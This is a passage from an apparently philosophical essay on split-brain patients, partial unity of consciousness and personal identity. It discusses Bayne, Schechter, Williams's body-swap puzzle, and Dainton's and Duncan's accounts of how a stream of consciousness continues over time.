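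Patients usually recover so well that the effects are easy to miss. Bayne notes in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) that they can drive and hold down jobs. The oddest complaint Schechter reports in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018) is trouble with the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt while the patient is trying to button it. A neurologist who examined patients in the 1940s found very little wrong with them. In the 1960s, a psychologist asked a patient, Bill Jenkins, to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. Jenkins scored zero using both hands. Two researchers who knew about similar operations on animals persuaded the psychologist to let him use one hand at a time, and he did well with his left hand alone.

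Testing one side at a time works because of how the nerves cross. Whatever appears to the left of the point you are looking at goes to your right hemisphere, and whatever appears to the right goes to your left. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left can produce speech. Normally the two share information through the corpus callosum.

In the classic test, an experimenter flashes the word "hot" on the left of a screen and "dog" on the right. According to Bekir, Hopf and colleagues in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), a patient whose speech areas are in the left hemisphere says he saw only "dog". When he uses his left hand to draw what he saw, he draws a fire, and he never reports a hot dog.

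When the patient J.W. was tested with the words "bow" and "arrow", he drew a bow and arrow, which looked as if he had combined the two words. In a later test, described in *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. This suggests that in the earlier test he had only drawn one word after the other.

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry showed split-brain patients a dollar sign in the left visual field and a question mark in the right. The patients named the question mark but, with their eyes closed, drew the dollar sign with the left hand. When asked what they had just drawn, they said it was the question mark.

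### From two answers to two subjects

Bayne sets out an argument that such patients have experiences that are not co-conscious. His example uses the words "key" and "ring", and the argument runs:

1. The patient has an experience of "key" and, at the same time, an experience of "ring".
2. If these experiences were co-conscious, he would have an experience of "key" and "ring" together.
3. He has no such experience.
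4. So the two experiences are not co-conscious.

The evidence for the third step is that the patient gives no sign, in speech or with either hand, of having seen both words. He could have had that experience and failed to report it. But people who glimpse more than they can report usually say so, and split-brain patients don't.

One could reject the first step by saying that the right hemisphere works without any experience, as a blindsighted person's brain seems to when it processes what it registers. The left hand would then be drawing pictures of things that nobody had consciously seen. Bayne answers that this can't follow just from the right hemisphere's lack of speech, because young children can't speak either. He also cites tests in which patients identified pictures shown to the right hemisphere, and responded to them emotionally, about as well as they did with pictures shown to the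 left.

Some patients' behaviour during experiments is further evidence. When a word had gone only to the right hemisphere, a patient's left hand sometimes traced letters on the back of the right hand, where the left hemisphere could feel them. Researchers had to tell patients to stop. In his review of Schechter's book, *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, Godfrey-Smith treats this as a good reason to think two minds were present. He considers whether the writing might be a compulsion, but it seems too well directed for that, since the hand wrote where the message would get through and not on the table.

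Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the experiences are not co-conscious. To conclude that there are two subjects, we also have to assume that any two experiences a subject has at the same time are co-conscious. The experiential view identifies selves with subjects but doesn't include this assumption, so it doesn't settle how to count them.

Someone who thinks the subject is the whole human being can say that Jenkins had both experiences, but not together. However, that answer lets the boundaries of the body decide which experiences belong to one self, which is odd for a view on which being a self is a matter of experience. Defenders of that view therefore have good reason to count subjects by co-consciousness, in which case a split-brain patient may be two selves.

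### The evidence for a single subject

The classic description implies that a patient can respond to what appears on the left only with the left hand. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested this on two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients had to detect, locate and identify shapes and pictures anywhere in the visual field, answering with the left hand, with the right hand or aloud. They did far better than chance, and how they answered made no difference, even when they felt confident. But they couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. The researchers concluded that the operation splits perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

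If a mute subject had seen the left side and a speaking subject the right, the speaking one should not have known what was on the left. Volz and colleagues reply that the information could have crossed in several ways. Nerve pathways deep in the brain survive the operation and may carry rough information about where something is. Either hemisphere may be able to control either hand for simple pointing. The patients had also had many years to learn cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up on small movements that the other causes, perhaps of the eyes or face.

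An older case shows how effective cross-cueing can be. A patient called L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that researchers flashed on his left, but he took longer over the larger ones. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Pinto's team answered that such cues carry very little information, and that patients don't need to develop them because they can move their eyes in daily life. Volz and colleagues point out that Pinto's team didn't publish reaction times for the spoken answers, and a delay like L.B.'s would have been a sign of cueing.

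Volz and colleagues also describe evidence for two streams of consciousness. In a 1994 experiment, split-brain patients searched for a target among distracting items. They were about twice as fast when half the items appeared on each side as when all appeared on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the items were divided. The patients' hemispheres seemed able to search independently, although a search might be fast without being conscious.

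Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, gave one of the 2017 patients, DDC, a simpler task. Two shapes appeared for 0.12 seconds, and he had to say whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but not when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the trials with one shape on each side, compared with 21% of the same-side trials, and he remarked that the former were easier.

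The researchers suggest that DDC has a unified consciousness, and that the operation destroyed only an automatic process that normally combines the two sides. But if one subject clearly saw a square and a circle together, it is hard to explain why he couldn't say whether they matched. His confidence shows that he believed he had seen both shapes, but people with memory loss have shown how wrong someone can be about his own experience. In a second experiment, DDC saw a shape and then, after a pause, a symbol that told him how to respond, and this time he could combine information from the two sides. But the pause gave the information time to cross from one side to the other, and two people could have done the same task by passing notes.

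de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, brought both camps together, with Pinto, Volz, Schechter and Bayne among the twelve authors. They agreed that patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field, and that perception is more divided than the control of action. They did not agree on what this means. There could be two subjects who coordinate what they do. Or there could be one whose experience is badly integrated, like that of somebody watching a film with the sound out of step with the picture. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to decide and that the true answer might lie somewhere between one and two.

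More recent work has not settled the matter. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* in March 2026, Michael Miller reported on German patients who had had the operation within the last few years. Some did a version of the 2017 task with eye-tracking, and he found no sign of unified control. Edward de Haan, a member of Pinto's team, again defended the 2017 findings but drew a weaker conclusion. The original paper had said that cutting the connection "does not create" two conscious perceivers, and he now said that it "does not necessarily" create two conscious agents.

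The German patients were tested sooner after surgery, which may matter. If the results differ only because DDC had longer to learn to pass information between his hemispheres, both could be correct, and we couldn't infer from either how many subjects there are.

### The patient with one centimetre left

The German group also included a man whose corpus callosum was only partly cut. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, the surgeon meant to cut the whole band of some 250 million fibres but stopped when an artery became dangerously congested, leaving about one centimetre intact at the back.

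Bekir and colleagues compared this man, BT, with three patients who had had the complete operation. They gave each of them five bedside tests. Each test had an uncrossed version, which one hemisphere could do alone, and a crossed version, which required information to get from one hemisphere to the other.

| Test | Uncrossed version | Crossed version |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the examiner is holding up | Fingers on the right | Fingers on the left |
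| Show where the examiner touched a finger | Answer with the same hand | Answer with the other hand |
| Name an object by touch | Object in the right hand | Object in the left hand |
| Copy a pattern with blocks | Left hand | Right hand |
| Make a gesture on spoken command | Right hand | Left hand |

A patient counted as disconnected on a test if he could do the uncrossed version but failed the crossed one, which for most tests meant doing no better than chance. BT's remaining fibres come from a part of the band that researchers associate with vision, so the team expected BT to pass only the visual test. The three patients with complete cuts showed the usual disconnection, although one couldn't do the finger-counting test properly. BT showed no disconnection on any test.

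The brain scans are consistent with this. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. Complete cuts disrupted this coordination across the brain, but patients with partial cuts kept it, including the one with a single centimetre of fibres left.

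BT's brain also had more time to reorganise than the others' did. He first took the tests 70 months after his operation, while they took them after 6, 26 and 34 months. Miller suspects that most reorganisation happens in the first year. If so, the difference matters little for the patients tested at 26 and 34 months, but the team has only begun to follow patients over time.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch told the 2026 symposium that BT's case fits integrated information theory, on which a conscious mind is a system whose parts affect one another in a maximally integrated way. According to this theory, at some point in the surgery, cutting a few more fibres turns one mind into two. BT would not have reached that point, while the other three patients would have passed it. However, nobody has tested patients close to this boundary. The bedside tests measure whether information crosses between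 the hemispheres, so they support Koch only if that is a good guide to whether experiences are co-conscious.

### How many subjects there might be

In 1971, Thomas Nagel considered the possible ways of counting the minds in a split-brain patient and rejected them all. Most current positions resemble one he considered.

Schechter thinks that at least some patients contain two subjects, whom she calls R and L after the hemispheres. She admits that the patients differ and that one, N.G., may not fit her account. She finds it most striking that the others have two unities. The word "ring" is fully available to one set of thoughts and intentions, and "key" is just as available to another.

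On Pinto's view there is one subject, who sees both sides but can't compare them. This view fits how patients behave and what they say about themselves. Schechter responds to the argument from unified control in a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025). She grants that information about movement may remain integrated after the operation, but argues that this would be very different from what people usually mean by the unity of consciousness. Her reply seems right, because a patient's ability to use his hands together doesn't establish that he sees "key" and "ring" together.

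Bayne defends a switch model, on which the patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. The patient is conscious of "ring" when he speaks and of "key" when he draws, but never of both at once. Bayne thus rejects the first step of the argument for disunity. On his model there is one self, which is what the patient's family would say. The 1994 search experiment challenges the model because both hemispheres seemed to be working at the same time. To save it, Bayne would have to say that at any moment one of them was searching without experience.

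Godfrey-Smith takes seriously a fourth option, on which a patient has one mind in daily life and two during an experiment. If a mind is a pattern of activity, an experiment that feeds different information to each hemisphere might divide the pattern without any further surgery. He adds that the single mind of daily life might then have to depend partly on things outside the brain, such as the eye movements that let both hemispheres receive the same scene.

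### Partial unity

The remaining possibility is harder to imagine. Suppose a patient feels anxious while the word "key" reaches his right hemisphere and "ring" reaches his left. We can label his experiences:

- **A** is seeing "key".
- **B** is feeling anxious.
- **C** is seeing "ring".

According to the partial unity model, experience A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, but A is not co-conscious with C. For example, there is something it is like to see "key" while anxious, and something it is like to see "ring" while anxious, but nothing it is like to see "key" and "ring" together.

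Suppose experience A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, but A is not co-conscious with C. If co-conscious experiences always belong to the same subject, A shares a subject with B, and B with C, so A and C share one too. But if experiences that are not co-conscious always belong to different subjects, A and C have different ones. We can't keep both rules, and without both we can't tell from the experiences whether there is one subject or two.

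Emotional responses give some reason to believe in partial unity. A distressing picture that only the right hemisphere receives seems to affect the speaking patient's mood. This isn't surprising, since the operation leaves the deeper parts of the brain connected. Godfrey-Smith reports that many doctors and scientists who work with these patients informally accept something like partial unity for this reason.

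Schechter argues that partial unity is coherent, but doubts that moods are good evidence for it. R's anxiety could cause a second anxiety in L, perhaps through a racing heart that both can feel. There would then be four experiences, in two separate pairs. The patient would behave the same whether R and L shared one anxiety or each had their own, so deciding between these accounts would require counting his feelings of anxiety, and nobody knows how to do that.

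We can't picture partial unity, but that is a limit on our imagination and doesn't prove that partial unity is impossible. If you try to imagine A, B and C from the inside, you imagine them together, whereas in partial unity they are not all experienced together.

If partial unity is real, the experiential view can still hold that there is a self wherever there is experience, but it can't always give a definite number of selves. We accept that many things, such as clouds or hills, may have no definite number. This is much harder to accept if the view is about what *we* are, because there could then be no fact about how many of us are lying in a hospital bed. An animalist avoids the problem by counting one human animal, whatever is going on in its brain.

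### One person who says "I"

If Schechter is right that there are two subjects, the experiential view implies that there are two selves in a patient who says "I" and never "we". In a blog post also called *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter calls this a significant challenge to her own position. If L is the one speaking, why does L never mention R? When the left hand does something unexpected, the patient says something like "I must have done it unconsciously", never that the other one did it.

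Her explanation starts from how people ordinarily tell themselves apart from others. There is one body that I feel from the inside and move directly, and other people have different ones. But R and L share a body, so neither can say "the one in this body is me and the one in that body is you". Each can tell the whole patient apart from other people, but can't tell itself apart from the other.

Schechter thinks L wouldn't notice that somebody else was moving the left hand. L would only notice that the body sometimes does things L didn't intend, which is a familiar experience. A person who keeps quitting a drug and going back to it within hours asks what is wrong with *her*, and doesn't conclude that a stranger is using her body. Split-brain patients had also lived with uncontrollable seizures and knew that a surgeon had operated on their brains.

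Schechter then argues that being a person requires the ability to think of oneself as the object of other people's thoughts. People can feel embarrassed in front of one another, make promises and hold grudges. R can't feel shy in front of L, just as you can't feel shy in front of your own hand. Since R and L can't relate to each other as two persons, together they make up one person.

Being unable to tell two things apart doesn't normally make them one thing. Whether a star is single or double, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell. But persons may be different, because being a person is partly a matter of how one deals with others. If a split-brain patient's left hand takes something from a shop without paying, the shopkeeper has only one customer to deal with. This reasoning doesn't extend to subjects of experience, because whether there is something it is like to see "key"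 doesn't depend on anyone's social relations.

Schechter's account therefore fits well with the distinction between selves and persons, since there can be two selves and one person. It fits less well with the experiential view as a claim about what we are. If each of us is a self, a split-brain patient is two of us. Schechter says that R and L together are one of us, and that neither is one of us alone. So on her account, being a subject is not enough to be one of us. Requiring reflective self-awareness instead wouldn't reduce the number of selves to one, because she thinks that R and L each have thoughts about themselves.

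The patient's words raise a similar problem. When he opens his eyes, sees the paper and says "I drew a dollar sign", L is speaking but R made the drawing. If "I" refers to the self who is speaking, the sentence is false. It is more natural to think that he is right, and that "I" refers to the whole human being. A defender of the experiential view must then either accept that people can say "I" without referring to a self, or deny that there are two selves.

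If R is a subject with its own interests, it can be distressed by something that L can't describe. So a researcher who asks a patient whether an image upset him should let him answer with his left hand as well as aloud.

### Twins who share brain tissue

A split-brain patient may contain two subjects where we expected one person. Conjoined twins who share brain tissue are the opposite case, because we count two people but they may share experiences. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalamuses, which relay signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family reports that each can sometimes tell what the other is seeing, and that Tatiana once tried to scrape ketchup off her tongue when only Krista was eating it.

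We can't tell from such reports whether the girls shared one taste or had one each. If ketchup in Krista's mouth causes a taste in Krista and a similar taste in Tatiana, there are two subjects with unusually close connections. If there is only one taste, it is co-conscious with Krista's other experiences and also with Tatiana's, while Krista's thoughts are not co-conscious with her sister's, which is the pattern of A, B and C.

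A shared taste would also be a problem for the idea that my experiences are given to me in a way they are given to nobody else. It would be compatible with the premise that every experience has a subject, but the taste would have two subjects, and we could no longer use for-me-ness to distinguish them.

Nobody doubts that the Hogans are two people, whichever account of the taste is correct. Yet if split-brain patients are partially unified, most of us would say that each of them is one person. The same pattern of experience would then occur in two people in one case and one person in the other, so we can't be counting people by that pattern alone. Schechter's account explains the difference well. Each twin has her own limbs to feel and move, so she can tell herself apart from her sister, get annoyed with her and complain about the ketchup, whereas R and L can't do these things.

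A defender of the experiential view could answer that the patterns differ, because the twins would share a few sensations and lead otherwise separate mental lives, whereas R and L have nearly everything in common except what an experimenter keeps apart. The number of selves would then depend on how much experience is shared. But sharing comes in degrees, and there seems to be no particular amount at which two selves become one.

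Conjoined twins also create a difficulty for animalism. Madden discusses them together with split-brain patients, because in both cases there seem to be more of us than there are animals. Twins with two heads and a single body below the neck have separate brains, and one can have a headache while the other feels fine. If they are a single organism, an animalist has to say that only one of us is there, or explain how one animal can be two of us. The experiential view gives the answer most people would give, that there are two, because one is in pain and the other isn't.

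## Identity over time through a continuous stream of consciousness

Having experience may make something a self at a given moment, but we also need a relation between earlier and later selves to determine which of Tuesday's selves, if any, is the same as a given self from Monday.

We are asking what this relation is, not how other people could detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with fingerprints. A court may treat matching fingerprints as evidence that you are the criminal, but the match does not make you the same person as the criminal.

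Defenders of the experiential view can look to experience itself for what makes someone the same self over time. On what Duncan calls the phenomenal approach, you survive as long as your stream of consciousness continues, or as long as you keep something the stream depends on, such as the capacity for consciousness, which you still have in dreamless sleep. Your memories, beliefs and character could all change. Supporters disagree about how rich the experience has to be. Dainton and Bayne think a few bodily feelings would be enough, Peter Unger requires something more sophisticated, and Duncan thinks the experience must at least be able to include some awareness of oneself.

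### Williams's puzzle

Dainton and Bayne start from a puzzle in Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970), in which two people, whom I will call Alan and Ben, seem to swap bodies. A machine takes the information out of each man's brain and puts it into the other's. Afterwards, the person with Alan's body has Ben's memories and character, and the person with Ben's body has Alan's. Before they enter the machine, the experimenter announces that he will later pay one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks each man to choose, selfishly, whether the person with Alan's body or the person with Ben's should get the money.

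Suppose each man asks for the money to go to his own present body, and the experimenter does what Alan asked. The person he tortures, in Ben's body, will remember making this choice and regret it. The person who gets the money, in Alan's body, will remember asking for the opposite and feel lucky. It seems that Alan and Ben have changed bodies, and that each should have asked for the money to go to the body that would have his memories.

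Williams then tells a second story. Someone says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning and everything else you now remember. That is no comfort, because people can wake up after an accident with no memory and in great pain. Nor does it help to hear that you will have false memories of some other life. Yet this is just what happens to Alan in the experiment, as Williams shows with a series of cases. In each case, torture follows:

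1. An operation destroys all of Alan's memories.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It also gives him false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. His new character and memories fit Ben's life.
5. The surgeons copy them from Ben's brain and leave Ben as he was.
6. They also put Alan's character and memories into Ben.

Alan clearly has reason to be afraid in case 1, and it is hard to find a later case in which his fear stops making sense. Cases 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to Ben. But case 6 is the body swap, in which Alan supposedly had nothing to fear from what happened to his old body.

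We could say that some of the middle cases are borderline. Williams thinks this answer might satisfy onlookers but would be useless to Alan, who can't prepare himself for a pain that is neither definitely his nor definitely someone else's. Williams ends the article unsure which choice would be wise.

### Moving the psychology and moving the stream

Dainton and Bayne think we can defuse the puzzle by distinguishing psychological from phenomenal continuity. Gottlieb describes the device they imagine for each. A brain-state transfer device moves your memories, beliefs and character to another brain. A stream diverter redirects your flow of consciousness to another brain and leaves your psychology where it was.

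In the full swap, you and a man named Smith undergo both procedures at once. Your stream and your psychology go to Smith's brain, and his come to yours. You would experience looking out from your chair and then, without a break, from Smith's, and you would still remember your own life. Dainton and Bayne conclude that you would have Smith's body, so keeping the same body is not enough for survival.

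In the psychology swap, the stream diverter stays off. Your stream continues in your own brain, but Smith's memories and character replace yours. They conclude that you would still be in your chair, believing you were Smith, and that the person with your memories would be somebody else.

Williams's description leaves open where Alan's stream goes. If we imagine it going with his memories, the story sounds like a change of bodies, but if we imagine it staying in his original body, he has reason to dread the torture. Both reactions can be correct because they respond to different cases.

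This is a good diagnosis, but the two scenarios don't show that the stream matters most. In the full swap the stream goes with your psychology, and in the psychology swap it stays with your body. Someone could hold that, of your body, psychology and stream, you go wherever two of them go, and this theory would give the same answers as the phenomenal approach in both scenarios. A proper test has to move the stream alone. According to Conscious Entities' *Time travel consciousness* (2017), Giuliano Torrengo and Valerio Buonomo imagine a machine that does this, and argue that we go with the stream.

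| Scenario | What moves to Smith's brain | What stays | Where you are, on the phenomenal approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | Stream and psychology | Body | In Smith's body |
| Psychology swap | Psychology | Stream and body | In your own body |
| Stream swap | Stream | Psychology and body | In Smith's body |

The stream swap is much harder to judge. You would have Smith's body and memories and be convinced you had always been Smith. The person in your chair would have your body and memories and would deny that anything had happened. The thought that *you* would feel any pain in Smith's body is still somewhat persuasive, but it depends on understanding what it means for a particular stream to move.

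It is also doubtful whether a stream of consciousness could move without the person's psychology. According to a review of *The Phenomenal Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dainton admits that separating experience from psychology may be impossible, and the reviewer is fairly convinced that it is. To assess the stream swap, we need to know what makes a later experience part of the same stream as an earlier one.

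### How one moment connects with the next

Dainton begins his answer with co-consciousness, the relation that seems to be missing between a split-brain patient's experiences of "key" and "ring". He claims that experiences at slightly different times can also be co-conscious.

When you listen to a tune, you seem to hear the note C *giving way to* the note D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) calls this an experience of succession, as opposed to a mere succession of experiences. The present we experience therefore seems to last a short while, and William James called it the specious present. Dainton, quoted in the blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2013), says it lasts about a second at most.

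Suppose your experienced present lasts exactly one second, and a pianist plays three very short notes, C, D and E, 0.6 seconds apart.

- C and D are 0.6 seconds apart, so you experience them together.
- D and E are also 0.6 seconds apart, so you experience them together.
- C and E are 1.2 seconds apart, so you don't.

You may *remember* C when you hear E, but you don't hear C give way to E. They still belong to the same stream because D connects them. Dainton compares this to a chain, in which each link passes only through its neighbours.

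An earlier and a later experience are phenomenally continuous if a series of experiences connects them and each experience in the series is co-conscious with the next. This series resembles the overlapping chains of memory that answer Reid's story about the old general, but it doesn't require the person to recall anything. Clive Wearing's stream of consciousness may have continued all afternoon while he insisted that he had only just woken up.

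The philosopher Oliver Rashbrook objects that Dainton treats co-consciousness at a moment and co-consciousness across time as one relation when they are two. Setting aside partial unity, if A is co-conscious with B and B with C at a single moment, then A is co-conscious with C. This doesn't always hold across time, as the three notes show. Dainton thinks co-consciousness can't be analysed into anything simpler, so Rashbrook thinks we can describe only its logical behaviour, which differs between the two cases. Dainton can answer that we also know the relation from what it is like, since we experience two notes together in a tune as well as in a chord.

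A more serious worry is that experience might not be spread over time at all. On the retentional model, you hear D in a momentary experience that also represents C as just past. Your experience of C has already ended, so the two experiences don't overlap. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch suggest that consciousness is a succession of snapshots, each lasting about a tenth of a second. Galen Strawson rejects the metaphor of a stream and describes consciousness as "always shooting off, fuzzing, shorting out, spurting and stalling" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*). Dainton traces Strawson's belief in very short-lived subjects to this disagreement about how long streams last. So two people who both accept the phenomenal approach could disagree about whether a self lasts for a second or a whole day, because they disagree about what consciousness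 is like.

### Duncan's argument from a single thought

Most defenders of the phenomenal approach appeal to intuitions about imaginary machines. Duncan thinks that we have better evidence, and he sets it out in what he calls the Direct Argument:

1. Continuity in normal, unimpaired consciousness is sufficient for survival.
2. If so, we should accept the phenomenal approach.
3. So we should accept the phenomenal approach.

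To defend the first premise, he asks you to think "2 + 2 = 4". You can be certain that you are thinking it. But thinking takes time, if only a few milliseconds, and you can't think a whole thought without existing for as long as it takes. So you can be certain that you have lasted that long. The same reasoning applies from each moment to the next while your stream is unbroken. Identity is transitive, so the person at the start of the stream is the person at the end.

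The argument for the second premise works by elimination. If an unbroken stream is sufficient, then anything you could lose without breaking the stream is not necessary. That leaves theories on which the stream is one of several ways to survive, and Duncan shows how such theories can lead to contradictions. Suppose that a person survives if either his brain or his right arm does. Surgeons attach Peter's right arm to Quinton. Quinton is then Peter, because he has Peter's arm. The one-armed man with Peter's brain is also Peter. So Quinton is the one-armed man, which is absurd.

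Duncan argues against animalism by imagining that aliens destroy your body while you are in the middle of a thought. They spare only your cerebrum and keep it working so well that you notice nothing. You finish the thought, so you must have survived. But a detached cerebrum is not an animal, so you can survive without being the same animal. Some animalists reject the premise that a detached cerebrum is not an animal, because they think it can itself be an organism.

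Dainton argues against the memory theory by imagining a neuroscientist who erases all your memories of your own life while you are thinking "2 + 2 = 4". If you finish the thought, you have survived without those memories. A follower of Locke could reply that finishing it still takes a kind of memory, since you must keep "2 + 2" in mind to reach "= 4". But a theory that requires only a fraction of a second of memory has little to do with remembering one's past, and is hard to distinguish from Dainton's.

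### Whether short-lived subjects would have the same evidence

Suppose a series of very short-lived thinkers sits in your chair, each inheriting the brain states of the one before. One thinks "2 + 2" and the next thinks "= 4". The second would presumably feel as sure that she had thought the whole equation as you do when you think it. If so, your feeling sure doesn't prove that you existed throughout the thought.

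Duncan (2014), in *I Think, Therefore I Persist*, anticipates this objection and concedes that it works against weaker arguments. You believe that you have spent two hours digesting your lunch, but how things seem to you doesn't rule out that a series of people digested it in turn. Your memory of yesterday is better evidence, but it could be mistaken. He argues that a conscious thought is different because if you seem to be thinking "2 + 2 = 4", you are thinking it, and you can't notice a thought in this way and be wrong about whose it is.

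This protects you from mistaking someone else for the thinker of your *present* thought, but it is less clear that it protects your belief that you also thought the first half. By the time you reach "4", your awareness of "2 + 2" might depend on a trace it left behind, which a new thinker could inherit. Pruss (2022) raises a similar difficulty in a blog post on Descartes. If we become aware of our conscious states slightly after we have them, then someone in a "half-microsecond world" could be aware of a pain she never had. Kearns even argues in *Identity* that a person can think at a time without existing at that time. If so, thinking over a period would not prove that you existed throughout it.

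Duncan's best reply is that we are directly aware of a short thought as a whole. The evidence in the two cases then differs, because none of the short-lived thinkers is aware of the whole thought. This reply fits Dainton's account, on which an experience of C giving way to D itself takes time, so whoever has it must last through it. But a defender of the retentional model will say that each momentary thinker seems to be aware of the whole thought, and it is hard to see how introspection could show otherwise. The Direct Argument is therefore less certain than Duncan claims, but if experience is spread over time, it gives us good reason to believe that we last through a thought.

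Duncan has a second argument for people who doubt that we can be directly aware of anything that takes time. A picture of a peach has to be on a screen for about 40 milliseconds before you can identify it, so if you see that it is a peach, you must have already existed for a short time. A critic can say that an earlier thinker took in the first part of the light and passed the information on. Duncan answers that nobody then saw the peach, which he finds implausible, though it is less implausible to someone who already believes in the short-lived thinkers.

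To show that the same subject lasts a whole day and not just one thought, we must also assume that each experience has only one subject. Strawson could agree that a single subject thinks "2 + 2 = 4" but say that a new one replaces it before the next thought. If the stream really is unbroken, Duncan and Dainton can reply that some experience must span any such change. Whoever hears the notes C and D together is the subject of D, and so is whoever hears D and E together. If D has only one subject, these hearers are the same. The assumption seems safe in ordinary life, though the Hogan twins, who may share a taste, are a possible exception.

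### Whether the account is circular

Peter van Inwagen objects that the phenomenal approach assumes what it is meant to explain. He thinks we can't tell whether a situation contains one continuous consciousness until we know whether it contains one continuously existing thinker. The objection resembles Butler's complaint that memory presupposes identity, and it applies to the stream diverter. If we call the stream in Smith's brain "yours", we seem to have already decided where you are.

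Dainton can avoid the circle because his definition of a stream doesn't mention persons. He first groups experiences by whether they are co-conscious, then says that the experiences in each group have the same subject. You can recognise that you hear C and D together without first working out what makes you the same person as yesterday. Van Inwagen's point about how we find out also concerns evidence, whereas the phenomenal approach is a theory of what survival consists in.

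The drawback of Dainton's account is that it leaves co-consciousness unexplained. According to *Phenomenal Unity*, this is fine for some purposes, but a thorough treatment has to explain the relation. Some critics also doubt that they can distinguish co-consciousness over time from short-term memory of what has just happened.

Duncan answers the objection by looking at what gives us the capacity for consciousness, which is certain parts and the way they are arranged. If we are physical, these are probably parts of the brain, although Duncan stays neutral on that. To test whether an earlier and a later person could share a stream, he suggests asking whether the parts they have in common could still be conscious if all the others were removed. If a surgeon has replaced one neuron, they could, so the stream can continue, but they presumably couldn't if she has replaced the whole cerebrum. We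 can apply this test to brains without knowing whose they are, so it isn't circular.

The two replies disagree about some cases. Suppose that exact duplicates replace all your neurons almost instantly. Dainton thinks you would survive as long as the potential for continuous consciousness was never interrupted. He compares this to a train line's electrified rail, which can supply continuous power whether it is one long rail or several laid end to end. Under Duncan's test, nothing would remain to support a stream, because the people before and after the replacement share no neurons. The same test counts against the full swap with Smith, because your brain and his have no parts in common. Anyone who accepts Duncan's reply to the circularity objection should therefore doubt that the stream diverter could ever work.

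### When one stream becomes two

Dainton's approach makes it easy to imagine moving between brains, but it also makes it easy to imagine going to two places at once. Carl is listening to music and hears C. His stream then divides. In one body, Dan hears C giving way to D. In another, Fred hears C giving way to F. Both have an experience that is directly co-conscious with Carl's, so both are phenomenally continuous with him. If that is sufficient for identity, then:

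1. Dan is Carl.
2. Fred is Carl.
3. So Dan is Fred.

But Dan and Fred are in different rooms, and an hour later Dan has a headache and Fred doesn't. It seems they can't be the same person, so they can't both be Carl. Duncan's test doesn't prevent the problem, because both pass if each receives one half of Carl's brain and either half can support consciousness by itself.

Duncan thinks we can argue from the unity of consciousness that a stream cannot divide, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. He has a strong motive to rule out division, because if Carl's stream divided while he was thinking "2 + 2 = 4", Dan and Fred would both finish the thought. By Duncan's standard, each could be certain that he had thought all of it, and so had existed when it began. Unless Dan is Fred, or two people had been thinking one thought, at least one of them would be wrong. Relying on the impossibility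 of division is risky, because some researchers believe that split-brain surgery has already turned one stream into two.

If division is possible, we could say that Carl is only one of the two, but nothing about Dan makes him a better candidate than Fred. Someone who believes in souls could say that Carl's soul went to one of them and that nobody can tell which.

We could also say that Carl is neither, because continuity preserves identity only when it doesn't branch. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes Carl's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If Fred's half of the operation had failed, Carl would have woken up as Dan. Because it succeeded, Carl no longer exists, although nothing is different for Dan. Williams raised the same objection to cases 5 and 6, where a change to Ben was supposed to remove Alan's reason for fear.

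David Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared everything until the division. C's experience would then have had two subjects. This preserves the transitivity of identity, but it means we can't count the selves in a room by looking only at what is happening now. If Carl's stream will divide next year, two people already share it.

Dainton accepts that both are Carl. He argues that the idea of one subject with several streams at once isn't absurd, and the Notre Dame review reports that he compares division to time travel. If you travelled back and met your younger self, one of you might have a headache and the other not, but you would still be one person. So Dan's headache doesn't prove that he isn't Fred. The analogy is imperfect, because the younger traveller will grow into the older one, whereas Dan and Fred may have no further connection. Dainton's answer also creates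 a problem for the experiential view. If one subject can have two separate streams, then a split-brain patient's two streams, if he has them, don't show that he is two selves.

Derek Parfit instead concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters in survival. As Gottlieb summarises his view, identity matters only because it normally brings psychological continuity, and we can have what matters without literally surviving. Carl can then expect nearly everything he wants from the future twice over, whether or not we call either man "Carl". A defender of the phenomenal approach can say the same about phenomenal continuity, though Gottlieb would object that a stream of consciousness alone isn't enough to matter.

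Parfit also thought that some questions about identity are empty, meaning that they would have no answer even if we knew everything that happened. Pollock (2020) describes Parfit's example of a range of operations that replace more and more of his body and mind with Greta Garbo's. After the slightest operation the patient is still Parfit, and after the most complete one he isn't. It seems that no single cell or memory in between could determine whether he survives. Duncan's test is similar, because there may be no exact number of shared neurons at which a stream stops being the same one. Pollock goes further and argues that every question about identity in the range is empty.

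Williams would reply that this doesn't help the patient, who wants to know whether he will feel the pain. But this worry is less pressing for Carl than it was for Alan. Carl knows that Dan will feel pain, that Fred won't, and that the experience of each will follow directly from his own. Before the division, he has the same kind of reason to arrange a painkiller for Dan as he would for his own pain tomorrow, even if nobody can tell him whether Dan will be him.

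## Whether a self survives periods without experience

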